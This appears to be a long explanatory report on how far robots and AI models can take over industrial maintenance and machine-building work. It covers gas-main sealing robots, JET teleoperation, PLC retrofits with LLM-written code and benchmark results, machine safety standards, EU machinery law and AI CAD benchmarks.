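Old cast-iron gas mains have a joint every 12 feet (3.7 metres), which workers originally packed with jute fibre and often lead. The joints leak as they age, and workers have to dig up the street to reach each one from above. CISBOT, a robot from the US company ULC Technologies, crawls through the pipe and injects sealant into one joint after another. ENR reports that an operator controls the robot and that the gas keeps flowing while it works.

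CISBOT started work in 2009 and sealed 50,000 joints in its first 14 years, 33,000 of them in the UK, according to The Construction Index. It can travel up to 450 metres from one excavation, far enough to reach about 120 joints. Laboratory tests suggest that the seals will last 50 years, though none has been in the ground for nearly that long. The work is routine enough that the British gas distributor Cadent lists "robotic intervention" in its business plan the same way it lists other replacement spending.

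The robot needs a lot of human work. *CISBOT* (2017), a set of slides from the New York utility Con Edison, describes how the work is divided on six-inch pipes. Con Edison digs the hole and installs a special fitting through which the robot enters the live main, and ULC operates and maintains the robot. Each hole gives access to 25 joints, and Con Edison put the volume at over 2,500 joints a year, or about 100 holes.

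### Teleoperation at a fusion reactor

Unlike sealing a joint or coating a blade, the work JET's robots do involves taking things apart. In 2024, a team removed 66 tiles and other components from inside the reactor, according to the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) in *Impact of years of fusion experiments revealed by JET*. UKAEA, which is decommissioning JET, plans to remove about 3,700 more.

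Radiation and hazardous materials keep people out of the vessel, so the team works by teleoperation, controlling a robot from a distance. A long jointed boom carries a two-armed robot, MASCOT, through a port in the reactor wall. In the control room, an operator moves a matching pair of arms, and MASCOT copies the movements. The operator sees the work through cameras and feels it through motors in the control arms.

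Owen and Skilton, in *Remote Handling at JET*, describe how the feeling reaches the operator. Each joint of the control arm has a counterpart on the robot, and the system compares the two continuously. The torque of the robot's motor is

*T* = *k*(*q*₁ − *q*₂) + *b*(*v*₁ − *v*₂)

Here *q*₁ and *v*₁ are the position and velocity of the operator's joint, *q*₂ and *v*₂ are those of the robot's joint, and *k* and *b* are constants. The motor in the operator's joint produces the opposite torque, multiplied by a factor the operator selects.

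Suppose MASCOT is turning a wrench and the bolt sticks. The robot's arm stops while the operator's arm keeps moving, so the gap between their positions grows. Both torques rise, and the operator feels the bolt resist. If the bolt comes loose, the robot's arm catches up and the resistance drops. A mechanic holding the wrench would feel much the same, so teleoperation can use some of a mechanic's tacit skill without anyone having to describe it or train a model on it.

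The work takes a lot of labour and preparation. Running MASCOT and its boom requires at least four operators, and the control room usually has six because a second boom fetches tools and parts. JET has a special gripping tool for every type of tile. Planners rehearse each task in a virtual model of the reactor, and operators then follow written step-by-step procedures. JET's designers also planned for remote maintenance from the start. Even so, its systems couldn't operate fully autonomously when Owen and Skilton described them in 2017.

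A recent upgrade of the equipment took more than 400,000 hours, including research, testing and training, according to UKAEA. That is more than 100 hours for each of the 3,700 remaining components before anyone removes it. This somewhat overstates the preparation per component, because UKAEA also wants the technology for future fusion plants, but no factory could spend 100 hours preparing to replace a bearing.

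### Where teleoperation puts the skilled worker

Teleoperation takes skilled workers out of dangerous places but doesn't replace them. At JET, people steer the arms, check each planned path for collisions and decide what to do when a part doesn't move as expected. The workers also stay nearby. JET's control room is in the same building as the reactor, LEBO's operator stands below the turbine, and a CISBOT crew works from a hole in the road.

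In principle the operator could be in another city, so one experienced mechanic could repair machines at several plants in a day without travelling. This would be valuable where such mechanics are scarce. For the carton machine, though, somebody would still have to bring a robot to the gearbox, lock out the power and hand over tools. The connection would also have to be fast. If the operator's hand is moving at half a metre per second and the force signal arrives a fifth of a second late, the hand travels 10 centimetres before the operator feels that a bolt has given way. A controller on the robot would have to stop the wrench before then.

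The skills needed may also change. UKAEA's 2024 team included newly trained operators, which suggests that good procedures and special tools can replace some of the experience a mechanic would need. That works when planners know in advance what the operator will find. On a thirty-year-old machine with undocumented changes, the operator would need both a mechanic's judgement and practice with the robot.

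Teleoperation could eventually lead to autonomy, because robot foundation models learn from recordings of people steering robots. ENGIE notes that the Aerones robot records all its operations. A company that repairs thousands of similar blades could collect a very good training set for blade repair. A company that repairs a different old machine every day would collect a more varied set, with few examples of any one job.

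### Component swaps in data centres

Data centres are a good place to try more autonomous repair, since they contain thousands of similar machines in rows. Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat components, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's reporting. Two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, have been practising cable work in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025.

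The robots are still slower than technicians, tbreak reports. They have trouble with cables on the floor, and people have to open doors for them or guide them between buildings. Another robot takes inventory and is being tested for inspections, but its camera can't tell red indicator lights from green ones. One worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of some workloads. The robot doesn't work well enough yet, and the figure is one person's guess, but it shows how repetitive some of the work is.

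Microsoft's researchers have concentrated on transceivers, the small plug-in modules that connect a network cable to a machine. In experiments Microsoft describes, one robot arm pushes the surrounding cables aside and a second inserts the transceiver into the port. The researchers propose specialised robot modules, and they don't believe a humanoid body or a hand-like gripper suits most data-centre tasks, according to Data Center Dynamics. They also propose changes to the hardware itself, which a company that buys servers by the thousand can demand from its suppliers but the owner of a single carton machine from 1994 can't.

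### What humanoids do in factories

Humanoid robots have begun to work in factories, but they mostly carry things. At a Schaeffler car-parts plant in South Carolina, Agility Robotics' Digit carries 25-pound (11-kilogram) baskets from a press to a conveyor belt, about a minute's walk, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*. Agility's engineers map the area beforehand and specify where Digit picks up and puts down the baskets. Digit works behind a plexiglass barrier because it can't yet detect people nearby.

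The article cites a McKinsey consultant's estimate that around 200 humanoids work in factories, and describes their jobs as narrow and well defined. None of the jobs it mentions is maintenance. The humanoids that sort brackets at Mercedes-Benz and plug in connectors at CATL also do production work.

### Why an ordinary factory is different

Robots have succeeded at repair where there are many similar jobs, danger or cost keeps people out, the robot needs only a few actions, and people prepare the equipment for it. A factory with a mix of old machines mostly lacks these conditions, some more than others.

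Plant maintenance most clearly lacks a high volume of identical repairs. If each machine needs one new gearbox bearing every six years, even a plant with 50 identical carton machines would replace only about eight a year, compared with Con Edison's 2,500 pipe joints. Larger plants may have hundreds of similar motors or pumps, which are better candidates for robots than one-off machines.

Danger and access are also weaker reasons to use a robot on the carton machine. Once a mechanic has locked the machine out, reaching in is reasonably safe, and taking off a guard takes far less work than digging up a road. The case for a robot is stronger inside tanks, at great heights or near toxic materials, and many factories have a few such places.

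The range of actions may be the hardest condition to meet. CISBOT injects sealant, and the blade robots grind and coat a surface. Replacing the gearbox bearing requires many more kinds of action, from cutting metal to aligning the motor. JET's robots can handle more varied work, but only with a team of operators and many special tools.

A factory can prepare its machines for robots, but each type of machine needs its own preparation. Con Edison can use the same design of fitting at every hole, whereas a bracket or tool made for the carton machine's gearbox may not fit the next machine. Designing new machines for robots to maintain would help only as plants replace the old ones.

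A job doesn't have to meet all four conditions for a robot to be worthwhile. Meta's technicians can safely enter a data centre, but the number of identical parts may still justify a robot. JET's components vary, but its robot is worthwhile because people can't go in. The carton machine doesn't have large numbers of identical parts, and people can reach it safely.

Factories that each have too little work for a robot could partly solve this by sharing one. Aerones and ULC bring their robots and crews to the customer, so no single wind farm or gas company has to keep a robot busy all year. A contractor could do the same with a job that many factories need, such as cleaning or recoating the inside of a tank. Inspection needs much less preparation than repair, so one robot can already inspect ten packaging lines that it can't repair.

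## Replacing the controls of an old machine

A new sensor cable and bearing would get the carton machine running properly again, but its PLC would still be obsolete. Rockwell Automation, the maker of the PLC-5, says spare parts and skilled engineers are becoming scarce for old controllers like it. Replacing such a controller suits AI much better than replacing a bearing, because a large part of the job is reading, writing and testing code. The rest is tracing wires, connecting them and watching the machine move.

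### The order of the work

Suppose the carton machine has a PLC-5. A retrofit then goes roughly like this:

1. A controls technician surveys the machine and agrees with the plant how long it can stand still.
2. The technician lists every input and output and traces each wire to the device at its other end. Input 14 turns out to be the light beam.
3. The technician copies the program from the old PLC, or reconstructs it if no readable copy exists.
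4. An engineer assesses the hazards, including any that the new controls would add.
5. The engineer chooses the new PLC, its input and output cards, and any safety devices.
6. A programmer writes the new code and tests it away from the machine.
7. An electrician locks out the machine, removes the old PLC and connects the wires to the new one.
8. The technician and the electrician commission the machine, first one signal at a time, then one movement at a time, then with real cartons.
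9. They hand over the program, corrected drawings and instructions, and train the staff.

Siemens' *Rockwell Automation PLC-5 to SIMATIC S7 Application Conversion Guide* (2015) follows a similar order, from a site survey through hardware and software to training. For step 5, it lists equivalent parts, but the lists contain no replacement for several of the PLC-5's 48-volt input cards. An engineer replacing one of these cards has to add relays or change the sensors.

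### Ladder logic and the start button

Most programs of this age are in ladder logic, a graphical language that looks like a wiring diagram. The PLC works through the rungs from top to bottom in each cycle, which programmers call a scan. This rung starts and stops the conveyor motor:

```
|--+--[ Start ]--+--[ Stop OK ]--[ Guard closed ]--( Motor )--|
   |             |
   +--[ Motor ]--+
```

Items side by side must all be on, while either of two parallel branches is enough. When the operator presses start, the motor comes on. The running motor turns on the lower branch at the next scan, so the operator can let go of the button. "Stop OK" is on until somebody presses stop. A broken wire also turns it off, which stops the motor. "Guard closed" is an interlock, a condition that blocks an action unless it is met. If the guard opens, the motor stops and stays off until the guard is closed and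 somebody presses start again.

Suppose a programmer splits the rung in two. One rung turns on a bit when somebody presses start and turns it off only when somebody presses stop. The other runs the motor whenever the bit is on and the guard is closed. The new version starts and stops normally in a quick test, but the bit stays on while the guard is open, so the conveyor restarts by itself when the operator closes the guard.

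### A delay hidden in the old program

Some of a program's behaviour depends on the hardware it runs on, not just its code. Suppose a carton needs 0.3 seconds to settle after it breaks the beam, before the pusher can move. In 1994 the programmer had the program count 12 scans instead of using a timer. The old PLC took about 25 milliseconds per scan, so the count lasted about 0.3 seconds. A new PLC might take 2 milliseconds per scan. An exact translation of the program would still count 12 scans, but it would finish in 24 milliseconds, and the pusher would hit a carton that is still moving.

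An AI model might well identify the count as a probable delay, but it needs the old scan time to calculate the length. According to Siemens, the PLC-5 keeps its last and longest scan times in memory, so a technician can read them if someone thinks to do so before the electrician removes the controller.

The timing of inputs can change as well. A traditional PLC reads the inputs once per scan, and the whole program uses those values. Rockwell's newer ControlLogix controllers update data asynchronously with the logic, according to Rockwell Automation's *Output Data Update Flowchart*. The program could therefore detect a carton in the beam on one rung and no carton on a later rung of the same scan. Programmers can prevent this by copying the inputs into memory at the start of each scan, if they know that the old program relied on the inputs staying constant during a scan.

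Conversion software has existed for years and can convert the simple parts of a program. Rockwell Automation's *Convert a PLC-5/SLC program to ControlLogix* warns that most programs will need changes, and that a program can pass the software's check without having converted correctly. Siemens recommends redesigning the program for the new system instead of translating it line by line, and suggests that rewriting the whole application may be cheapest if the documentation is poor. Starting afresh is risky on a machine like this one, because the programmer may leave out an odd-looking rung that somebody added for a good reason.

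LLMs can translate programs between controller brands, with a moderate error rate. *Ladder Logic Translation using Large Language Models in Industrial Automation* (Ogundare, Ekpo and Wiggins, 2026) describes a system that converted a Rockwell program to Siemens format, using a fine-tuned LLM and fixed rules that corrected common mistakes. The system translated 396 of 437 program elements (90.6%) and 58 of 64 rungs correctly. The other six rungs would be quick to fix if the software marked them, but otherwise a reviewer has to check all 64. The test also covered only one program, in a newer file format than a PLC-5 produces.

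### Recovering a program that nobody can read

If the PLC still works but nobody can copy its program, an LLM can try to infer the rules from what the controller does. *Trace2ST* (Chang and Khan, 2026) tested this on 47 small programs. The researchers recorded each program's inputs and outputs for 4,000 scans of a tenth of a second each, or just under seven minutes. Claude received a summary of the recording and wrote a program that might have produced it. Other software ran that program on the recorded inputs and reported any mismatches. Claude could use this check up to three times.

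In 43 of the 47 cases, the new program reproduced the recording exactly. On new random inputs, the outputs matched on an average of 94% of scans. A conventional method without an LLM matched the recording equally well but matched only 40% of scans on new inputs, so the LLM had evidently found much of the programs' structure. When Chang and Khan altered ten of the programs but kept their names, Claude's versions followed the altered behaviour, which shows that it wasn't just recalling published code.

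The errors were mostly in parts of the program that did not run during the recording. On inputs designed to trigger rare events, such as a reset after a fault, agreement fell to 83%. For 31 imperfect programs, Chang and Khan then gave Claude one recording of such events, and agreement on further rare events rose from 80% to 98%. A recording may also not show the exact length of a delay. In one preliminary test, it showed only the minimum length of a timer, and Claude assumed 1 second when the true value was 1.5 seconds.

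A recording of the carton machine on a normal day would show how it packs cartons, but probably not what it does if the air pressure drops while the pusher is out. Somebody would have to lower the pressure deliberately to find out. It would be safer to take the old PLC to a workbench and imitate its inputs with switches, as long as the memory battery can preserve the program during the move.

The plant would also need a fast recorder. Chang and Khan note that plant archives typically store one value per second. That was enough to recover a program for the pump and valve of a water-treatment test plant, and the program matched later measurements almost perfectly. But a carton pusher can go out and back between two readings.

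### How well AI models write PLC code

Two systems from 2024, LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, set the pattern for later work. In LLM4PLC, as described in *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an LLM writes code, a compiler and a formal checker look for errors, and the LLM corrects them, with a person guiding the process. Agents4PLC divides planning, coding, debugging and checking among several LLM agents.

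*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC with its own system, using seven recent LLMs. On 117 self-contained blocks of code, LLM4PLC passed 30% on average, Agents4PLC 64% and SemaPLC 73%. A block passed if it met at least 80% of its formal requirements. The tasks came from the Agents4PLC benchmark. When PLC engineers first audited it, they found faulty marking criteria in 43 of the 117 tasks, so older scores on that benchmark aren't reliable.

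Chen and colleagues used a stricter standard. For 301 tasks, they ran the generated program beside a correct one and compared every output after every scan. Across eight LLMs and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. In one failure, the program had to remember a yes-or-no value for each of the last four items, as the carton machine might to track which cartons have glue. GPT-4o's program updated the four values in the wrong order, so the newest one overwrote all the others. A later reset hid the error, so the final outputs were correct. Checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of 157 failures of this general kind.

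Neither test includes a machine that responds to the code. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, added one by connecting the generated programs to simulated equipment with 100 tasks, such as positioning a table or passing a part from one device to another. The three studies all tested GPT-5.5:

| Study | What the code had to do | GPT-5.5's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Match a correct program on every scan | 84% |
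| Tu and colleagues | Meet most formal requirements of one block | 82% |
| Tu and colleagues | Work inside an existing project | 65 out of 100 |
| Kim and colleagues | Control one basic function of a machine | 84% |
| Kim and colleagues | Coordinate several functions of one job | 84% |
| Kim and colleagues | Coordinate separate jobs that share equipment | 25% |

In Tu's tests, GPT-5.5 could use SemaPLC's tools and correct its work. In the others, it had one attempt and no tools.

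The carton machine's main sequence is most like the tasks that coordinate several functions of one job, which GPT-5.5 did fairly well. However, the machine's whole program is far longer than most of these tasks require. In Chen's tests, the success rate was 87% when the correct program had at most 20 lines and 49% when it had more than 80. Failures could also be dangerous, since 65% of the runs with GPT-5.5's code on Kim's hardest motion-control tasks broke a safety rule.

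None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. The benefit of the elaborate workflows is less clear. Kim and colleagues tried four, including SemaPLC, and found no consistent improvement over asking GPT-5.5 directly. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt SemaPLC around GPT-4o, it passed 46% of their tasks, compared with 73% for GPT-4o alone, though they had to adapt the system and limit its budget.

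### Compilers, formal verification and simulated machines

A compiler catches code that breaks the rules of the language, such as a misspelt variable or a number where the program needs a yes or no. It would accept the version of the start circuit that restarts the conveyor by itself, because that version breaks none of those rules.

Formal verification can catch that error. An engineer states a rule, such as "the motor may start only on a scan when somebody is pressing start." A model checker then searches a mathematical model of the program for any sequence of inputs that breaks the rule. Here it would quickly find one: press start, release it, open the guard, close the guard. Ordinary tests may never try that sequence, since even 20 on-off inputs have over a million combinations on a single scan. The physics laboratory CERN built such a tool for its own controllers because wrong PLC logic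 there can damage equipment or injure people (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022).

PLCverif has trouble with timers. When Tu and colleagues ran it on 32 generated programs that contained timers, it couldn't show that any of their 174 requirements was either met or violated. The carton machine's missing-carton alarm depends on a timer, so the plant would have to test that part of the program by running it.

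The formal rules used to check the code can also be wrong. In one of Kim's tasks, a device had to hand a part to a receiver. Agents4PLC's code made the device hold the part until the receiver confirmed that it had it, but the receiver could confirm only after the device had let go. The system had written the same mistake into its formal rules, so the code passed every check and then waited forever.

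Simulated commissioning, often called virtual commissioning, would expose that mistake at once. Engineers connect the program to a software model of the machine, which moves its simulated parts and sends back sensor signals. In another example from Kim and colleagues, the program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes a little more slowly than usual, the lift rises without the part.

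The better program waits for a sensor to confirm the grip. Old machines often don't have that sensor, so the programmer must add one or use a fixed wait. The right wait depends on how fast that machine's worn cylinder moves, and a simulation can't supply that number unless somebody has measured it. Kim's simulator also leaves out contact forces and bending, and the researchers haven't compared its responses with those of real equipment.

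Some errors therefore appear only when the code runs on the real machine. The electrician may have swapped two wires, or a replacement sensor may switch off instead of on when a carton arrives. Low air pressure can slow the pusher, and damp cardboard can spring back. If an engineer built the simulation from the outdated drawing, the simulated light beam is also in the wrong place, and code that worked in the simulation will trigger the pusher at the wrong moment.

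Technicians find these errors by working slowly. They block the beam by hand and check that input 14 changes, then run the motor briefly to see which way it turns. An AI model could read the signals and suggest the next check, and an operator could block the beam. But once the machine moves under power, someone who can recognise trouble early enough to stop the machine has to be there.

### Hazards and safety functions

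ISO 12100, the international standard for machine risk assessment, sets out how to decide whether the altered machine is safe enough. The engineer defines how people will use the machine, including foreseeable misuse, and lists the hazards in every phase, from production to clearing jams. The engineer then estimates how severe an injury from each hazard could be and how likely it is. The first choice is to design the hazard out, followed by adding a guard or protective device, and then by warnings. An LLM can draft a good list of hazards from a description and photographs, but it may not learn that operators reach through a gap beside the guard, because the operators have little reason to mention it.

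Another standard, ISO 13849, sets how reliable a safety function must be, on a scale from level *a* to level *e*. The required level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. Suppose the pusher can crush a hand and cause permanent injury, operators open the guard twice a shift, and the pusher moves too fast to avoid. The guard circuit then needs level *d*, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running. A single guard switch wired to an ordinary PLC would rarely qualify. The engineer would normally add a safety relay or a safety PLC with two channels that check each other, and keep the ordinary program, whoever wrote it, out of that circuit.

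This limits the harm that bad AI-written code can do. If the conveyor program contains the restart error, a proper safety circuit still cuts the power when the guard opens and requires a separate reset before the machine can start. Bad code can still make the machine crush cartons and break the pusher.

### Who is legally responsible

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*). A plant doesn't have to recertify its existing machines on that date (Fabrico, *EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*), but it may have to recertify any it alters.

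Under the Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine counts as its manufacturer. This is a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer didn't foresee and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either extra guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. According to the certification company Nemko, the new manufacturer must carry out a full conformity assessment and attach a new CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. For a 1994 machine, the original technical file may no longer exist.

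Replacing a machine's control system is not always a substantial modification, though Intertek (2025), which also certifies products, gives it as an example of one. If the new PLC makes the carton machine do the same movements at the same speed, and the risks stay the same, the retrofit probably doesn't meet the definition. A better guard circuit alone wouldn't meet it either, since it reduces risk. But if the plant also uses the new PLC to run the pusher much faster, and must add a light curtain to the safety circuit to protect people from it, the firm that did the retrofit would probably become the manufacturer, even if it changed the pusher only in software.

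Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the Machinery Regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). A Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendment still gives 20 January 2027 as the Machinery Regulation's starting date. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moves machinery to another section of the AI Act's annex to avoid applying two overlapping sets of rules. This matters if a retrofit adds, for example, a camera that uses AI to detect people, but it matters little for a PLC program written by an AI model, because the installed program is ordinary fixed code.

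The United States has no federal equivalent of CE marking. OSHA holds the employer responsible for guarding the machine and doesn't approve machines. A firm that altered the controls may also face a lawsuit under state law if somebody gets hurt. Companies and people are responsible in both the EU and the United States, so a retrofit firm that uses AI-written code has a strong reason to have an engineer check the code.

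### Which steps need someone at the machine

| Step | Judgement | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | Dependent on someone at the machine | Somebody must open the cabinets and photograph what is there |
| List inputs and outputs | Dependent on someone at the machine | Tracing a hidden wire takes hands and a meter |
| Recover the program | Partly automatable | AI can explain or infer code, but a person must connect to the PLC and trigger rare events |
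| Assess hazards | Partly automatable | AI can draft the list, but a person must watch how operators behave and accept responsibility |
| Choose hardware | Automatable now, apart from safety devices | With a correct list of signals, it is mostly a catalogue search |
| Write and test code | Partly automatable | AI writes short blocks well but makes more errors in long programs, and real timings need measuring |
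| Rewire | Dependent on someone at the machine | It is varied manual work in a crowded cabinet |
| Commission | Dependent on someone at the machine | Wiring faults and wear show up only when the machine runs |
| Hand over | Partly automatable | AI can draft manuals and drawings, but somebody must compare them with the machine |

Companies already sell AI for the programming steps. Siemens released its Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes PLC code and creates operator screens, in April 2026 after trials with over 100 customers, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026). Chemical Industry Digest's *Siemens Launches Eigen Engineering Agent to Transform Automation Engineering* reports Siemens' claim that the agent works two to five times faster than manual methods. The robot maker KUKA, some of whose staff helped develop SemaPLC, reports 45%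 less PLC development time in its internal projects. Neither figure comes from a controlled comparison, and both companies benefit from reporting large gains.

Even if the figures are right, they apply only to the programming part of a retrofit. Suppose the carton machine's retrofit takes 120 hours of labour, of which 40 go into recovering, writing and testing the program. KUKA's 45% reduction would save 18 hours, or 15% of the total. Siemens' range would save 20 to 32 hours, or at most 27%. If AI did all the programming without help, the other 80 hours of work would remain.

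The programmer could spend much less time at the plant. An electrician could trace and connect the wires while an engineer elsewhere reviews the AI model's code and monitors the signals over a network. During commissioning, the electrician would also have to judge whether a movement looks wrong, which is often the programmer's job now.

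## Designing and building a one-off machine

Suppose the food plant also wants its carton machine to put six 1-kilogram packs of rice into each carton, at 40 cartons a minute. New controls don't change what the machine can pack, and its old air cylinder pushes too roughly for this job. A machine builder therefore designs a new infeed, a unit that lines up six packs and pushes the row into the open carton. Nobody sells an infeed that fits this machine, so the builder will make only one.

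### From the request to the acceptance test

First, the builder's engineers visit the plant, study the process and write down the requirements, as one builder describes in *Custom Automation Solutions*. For the infeed, they measure the free floor space, weigh the packs and ask which other products the plant might run later. Then they compare concepts. Dropping the row through a trapdoor would be quick, but it requires cartons that open at the top, and this machine's cartons open at the side, so they decide to push the row from behind.

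Next they calculate loads and speeds, build a 3D model in CAD (computer-aided design) software and draw every part. The drawings include tolerances, the amounts by which a finished dimension may differ from the intended one. Matrix's *custom machines a cost effective design and build process* describes how the company reviews the drawings with the customer before ordering anything and quotes a firm build price only after finishing the design.

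After the firm has built and debugged the infeed in its own workshop, the infeed has to meet agreed targets in an acceptance test, such as 40 cartons a minute with at most one jam per 1,000 cartons. The firm and the customer usually repeat the test after installation at the plant.

### Sizing the pusher's motor

The pusher is a plate on a carriage, and a toothed belt pulls the carriage along a rail. At 40 cartons a minute, each carton gets 1.5 seconds. The engineer allows 0.6 seconds for a push of 0.3 metres and leaves the rest for pulling the plate back and bringing up the next carton. The plate accelerates at 5 m/s² for 0.2 seconds, reaching 1 m/s after 0.1 metres. It then slows at 2.5 m/s² and stops 0.2 metres further on.

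While the plate accelerates, the belt has to speed up the carriage and the packs and overcome the friction under the packs. If the rail's own friction is small enough to ignore, the force is

*F* = (*M* + *m*)*a* + *μmg*

Here *M* is the mass of the carriage and plate (2 kg), *m* is the mass of the packs (6 kg), *a* is the acceleration and *g* is gravity (9.81 m/s²). The coefficient of friction *μ* is the ratio of the friction force to the packs' weight, and the engineer assumes 0.3 for plastic film on steel. The force is then 8 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 × 9.81, or 57.7 newtons.

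The belt runs over a pulley with a radius of 0.025 metres, so this force requires a torque of 57.7 × 0.025 = 1.44 newton-metres. The motor also has to spin up its own rotor and the pulley, which have a combined moment of inertia of 0.0003 kg·m². At an angular acceleration of 5/0.025 = 200 rad/s², this takes another 0.06 newton-metres. The total is 1.50 newton-metres, so a motor with a peak torque of 2.0 newton-metres seems to have plenty in reserve.

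But the 0.3 was a guess. The table shows what happens if it is wrong.

| Coefficient of friction | Torque needed | Friction slows the packs at | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 (glossier film) | 1.28 N·m | 1.5 m/s² | Packs run ahead of the plate |
| 0.3 (as assumed) | 1.50 N·m | 2.9 m/s² | Works as designed |
| 0.6 (spilled glue) | 1.94 N·m | 5.9 m/s² | Almost no torque in reserve |

The slippery film causes the worse problem, although it needs the least torque. The plate can push the packs but can't hold them back, so only friction slows them. Packs in this glossier film leave the plate as soon as it brakes and hit the far end of the carton at about 0.64 metres per second. A bigger motor wouldn't help. The plate would have to brake more gently, at perhaps 1.4 m/s², and the push would then take 0.74 seconds. If the rest of the cycle stayed the same, output would fall below 37 cartons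 a minute and the infeed would fail its acceptance test.

Variation between packs can cause a similar surprise. Suppose each pack is 40 millimetres wide, give or take 1, and the carton's opening is 246 millimetres, give or take 1.5. A row of six packs is 240 millimetres wide on average, leaving a gap of 6. If the seven dimensions vary independently, engineers commonly combine their tolerances as √(6 × 1² + 1.5²) = 2.9 millimetres, so nearly every carton has at least 3 millimetres to spare. But if the filling machine puts slightly too much rice in every pack, all six are too wide at once. The row can then reach 246 millimetres and will jam in a narrow carton.

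An LLM can do this arithmetic in seconds, and a good one would probably flag the friction coefficient as uncertain. Somebody has to measure it on the plant's own packs, which doesn't take much skill. They put a pack on a steel plate and tilt the plate until the pack slides. The tangent of that angle is the coefficient of static friction, so 17 degrees means about 0.3. Finding out that the plant plans to change its film next year is harder, because the engineer has to ask the right person.

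### Getting the shape right

CAD software stores a part as a series of steps, such as drawing an outline, giving it thickness and cutting a hole. An engineer can change one dimension and the rest of the part adjusts. An LLM can write these steps as code.

*BenchCAD* (2026) tests whether a model can write code to rebuild a part from pictures, and covers 106 families of industrial parts. One of its developers wrote in May that models got the outline roughly right but left out threads and rounded edges. Models have improved a great deal since. Stevenson (2026), in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark*, reports that scores rose from about 20% to 95.9% in eight months, with GPT-6 Astra in the lead.

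Copying a part from pictures is easier than most design work, though. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3% on that test, according to Vellum, but only 44.4% on a newer version that includes engineering drawings, assemblies of several parts and circuit boards. Fable 5.2, which came out in November, scored 83.5% on the newer version (Stevenson, 2026, *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future*), so low scores in this field evidently rise quickly.

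A new infeed has to fit its carton machine, which the designer knows partly from drawings, so reading drawings matters as much as modelling. *MechVQA* (2026), a set of 21,000 questions about 3,300 mechanical drawings, attributes models' mistakes to more than misread print. A model also has to work out, for example, that a circle in one view and two dashed lines in another are the same hole. In *Enginuity* (2026), which uses diagrams from US military service manuals, models found 61–87% of the labelled components, but their answers to experts' questions scored only 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5. Large sheets add another difficulty, according to *LED-BENCH* (2026), because the answer to one question may be spread over several parts of the sheet.

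Newer AI models do well at rebuilding a single part from a clean drawing. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 systems on 40 such drawings and 60 written descriptions. The systems had to produce editable CAD models, and software compared the shape and dimensions of each with a reference. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 84.7% on the drawings and 61.0% overall, which implies only about 45% on the descriptions if every task counts equally. One description listed 86 dimensions for a single plate. Some marks may have been lost because of how the CAD models were built, since a correct dimension earned credit only if the checking software could find it.

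Scores also depend on how the agent uses the CAD program. In *CADWorld* (Ma, Li and Li, 2026), agents had to operate the program through its screen, and the best completed 17.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 87.0% for a human expert. This weakness matters less for CAD programs that accept code, because the agent can write code instead of using the screen.

*RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company JD Industrial, is the closest test to a machine builder's usual parts. It uses text, drawings, renderings and product photographs from 19 categories of factory-automation equipment. GPT-5.5 produced a valid CAD model for 93% of the single parts, but on average the surfaces of those models overlapped the reference by only 14%. That measure is harsh, since a thin wall slightly out of place gets almost no credit. However, the researchers rescaled each CAD model before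 comparing it, so a bracket at half the right size could still score full marks, even though it would be useless on the infeed. The AI models also left out fine details and put components in the wrong place in assemblies.

### From a plausible shape to a working mechanism

A part designed by AI can look right and still break a requirement. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight AI models, all now outdated, on writing CAD programs for 300 parts. Of the programs that produced a valid solid, 58.1% broke at least one stated requirement or basic manufacturing rule, such as a minimum wall thickness.

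Other faults appear only when somebody changes the design. In one part, a dimension that should have controlled only the radius of a flange also changed the cone above it and moved the bolt holes. At the smallest radius, the stress in the part was three times that in the reference design. An error like this in the infeed's model could go unnoticed until an engineer widened a mounting plate by a centimetre and the holes no longer matched the old machine's frame. The same AI models were much better at editing a correct design than at creating one from scratch. The best made 72% of the requested changes without damaging anything else, which is encouraging for a builder with a library of earlier machines.

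Engineers check strength with finite-element analysis, in which software divides a part into thousands of small pieces and calculates how each one deforms under load. AI agents can also run this software. ALL-FEM, one of the systems covered in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), divides the work among nine LLM roles, including a planner, a coder and a corrector. But the result depends on the assumed loads, so if the engineer's guess about friction is wrong, the simulation will be wrong too, however well the agent runs it.

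Agents can also get loads wrong themselves. In *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), one agent entered a load as a pressure when the task called for a force. *EngiWorld* tested seven models on 306 tasks in 26 engineering programs for design, simulation, machining, electronics and buildings. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 44.7 out of 100. The models did worst when they had to pass a design from one program to the next, completing only 6 of 168 such runs. In one case, a file lost its scale when it was moved between programs.

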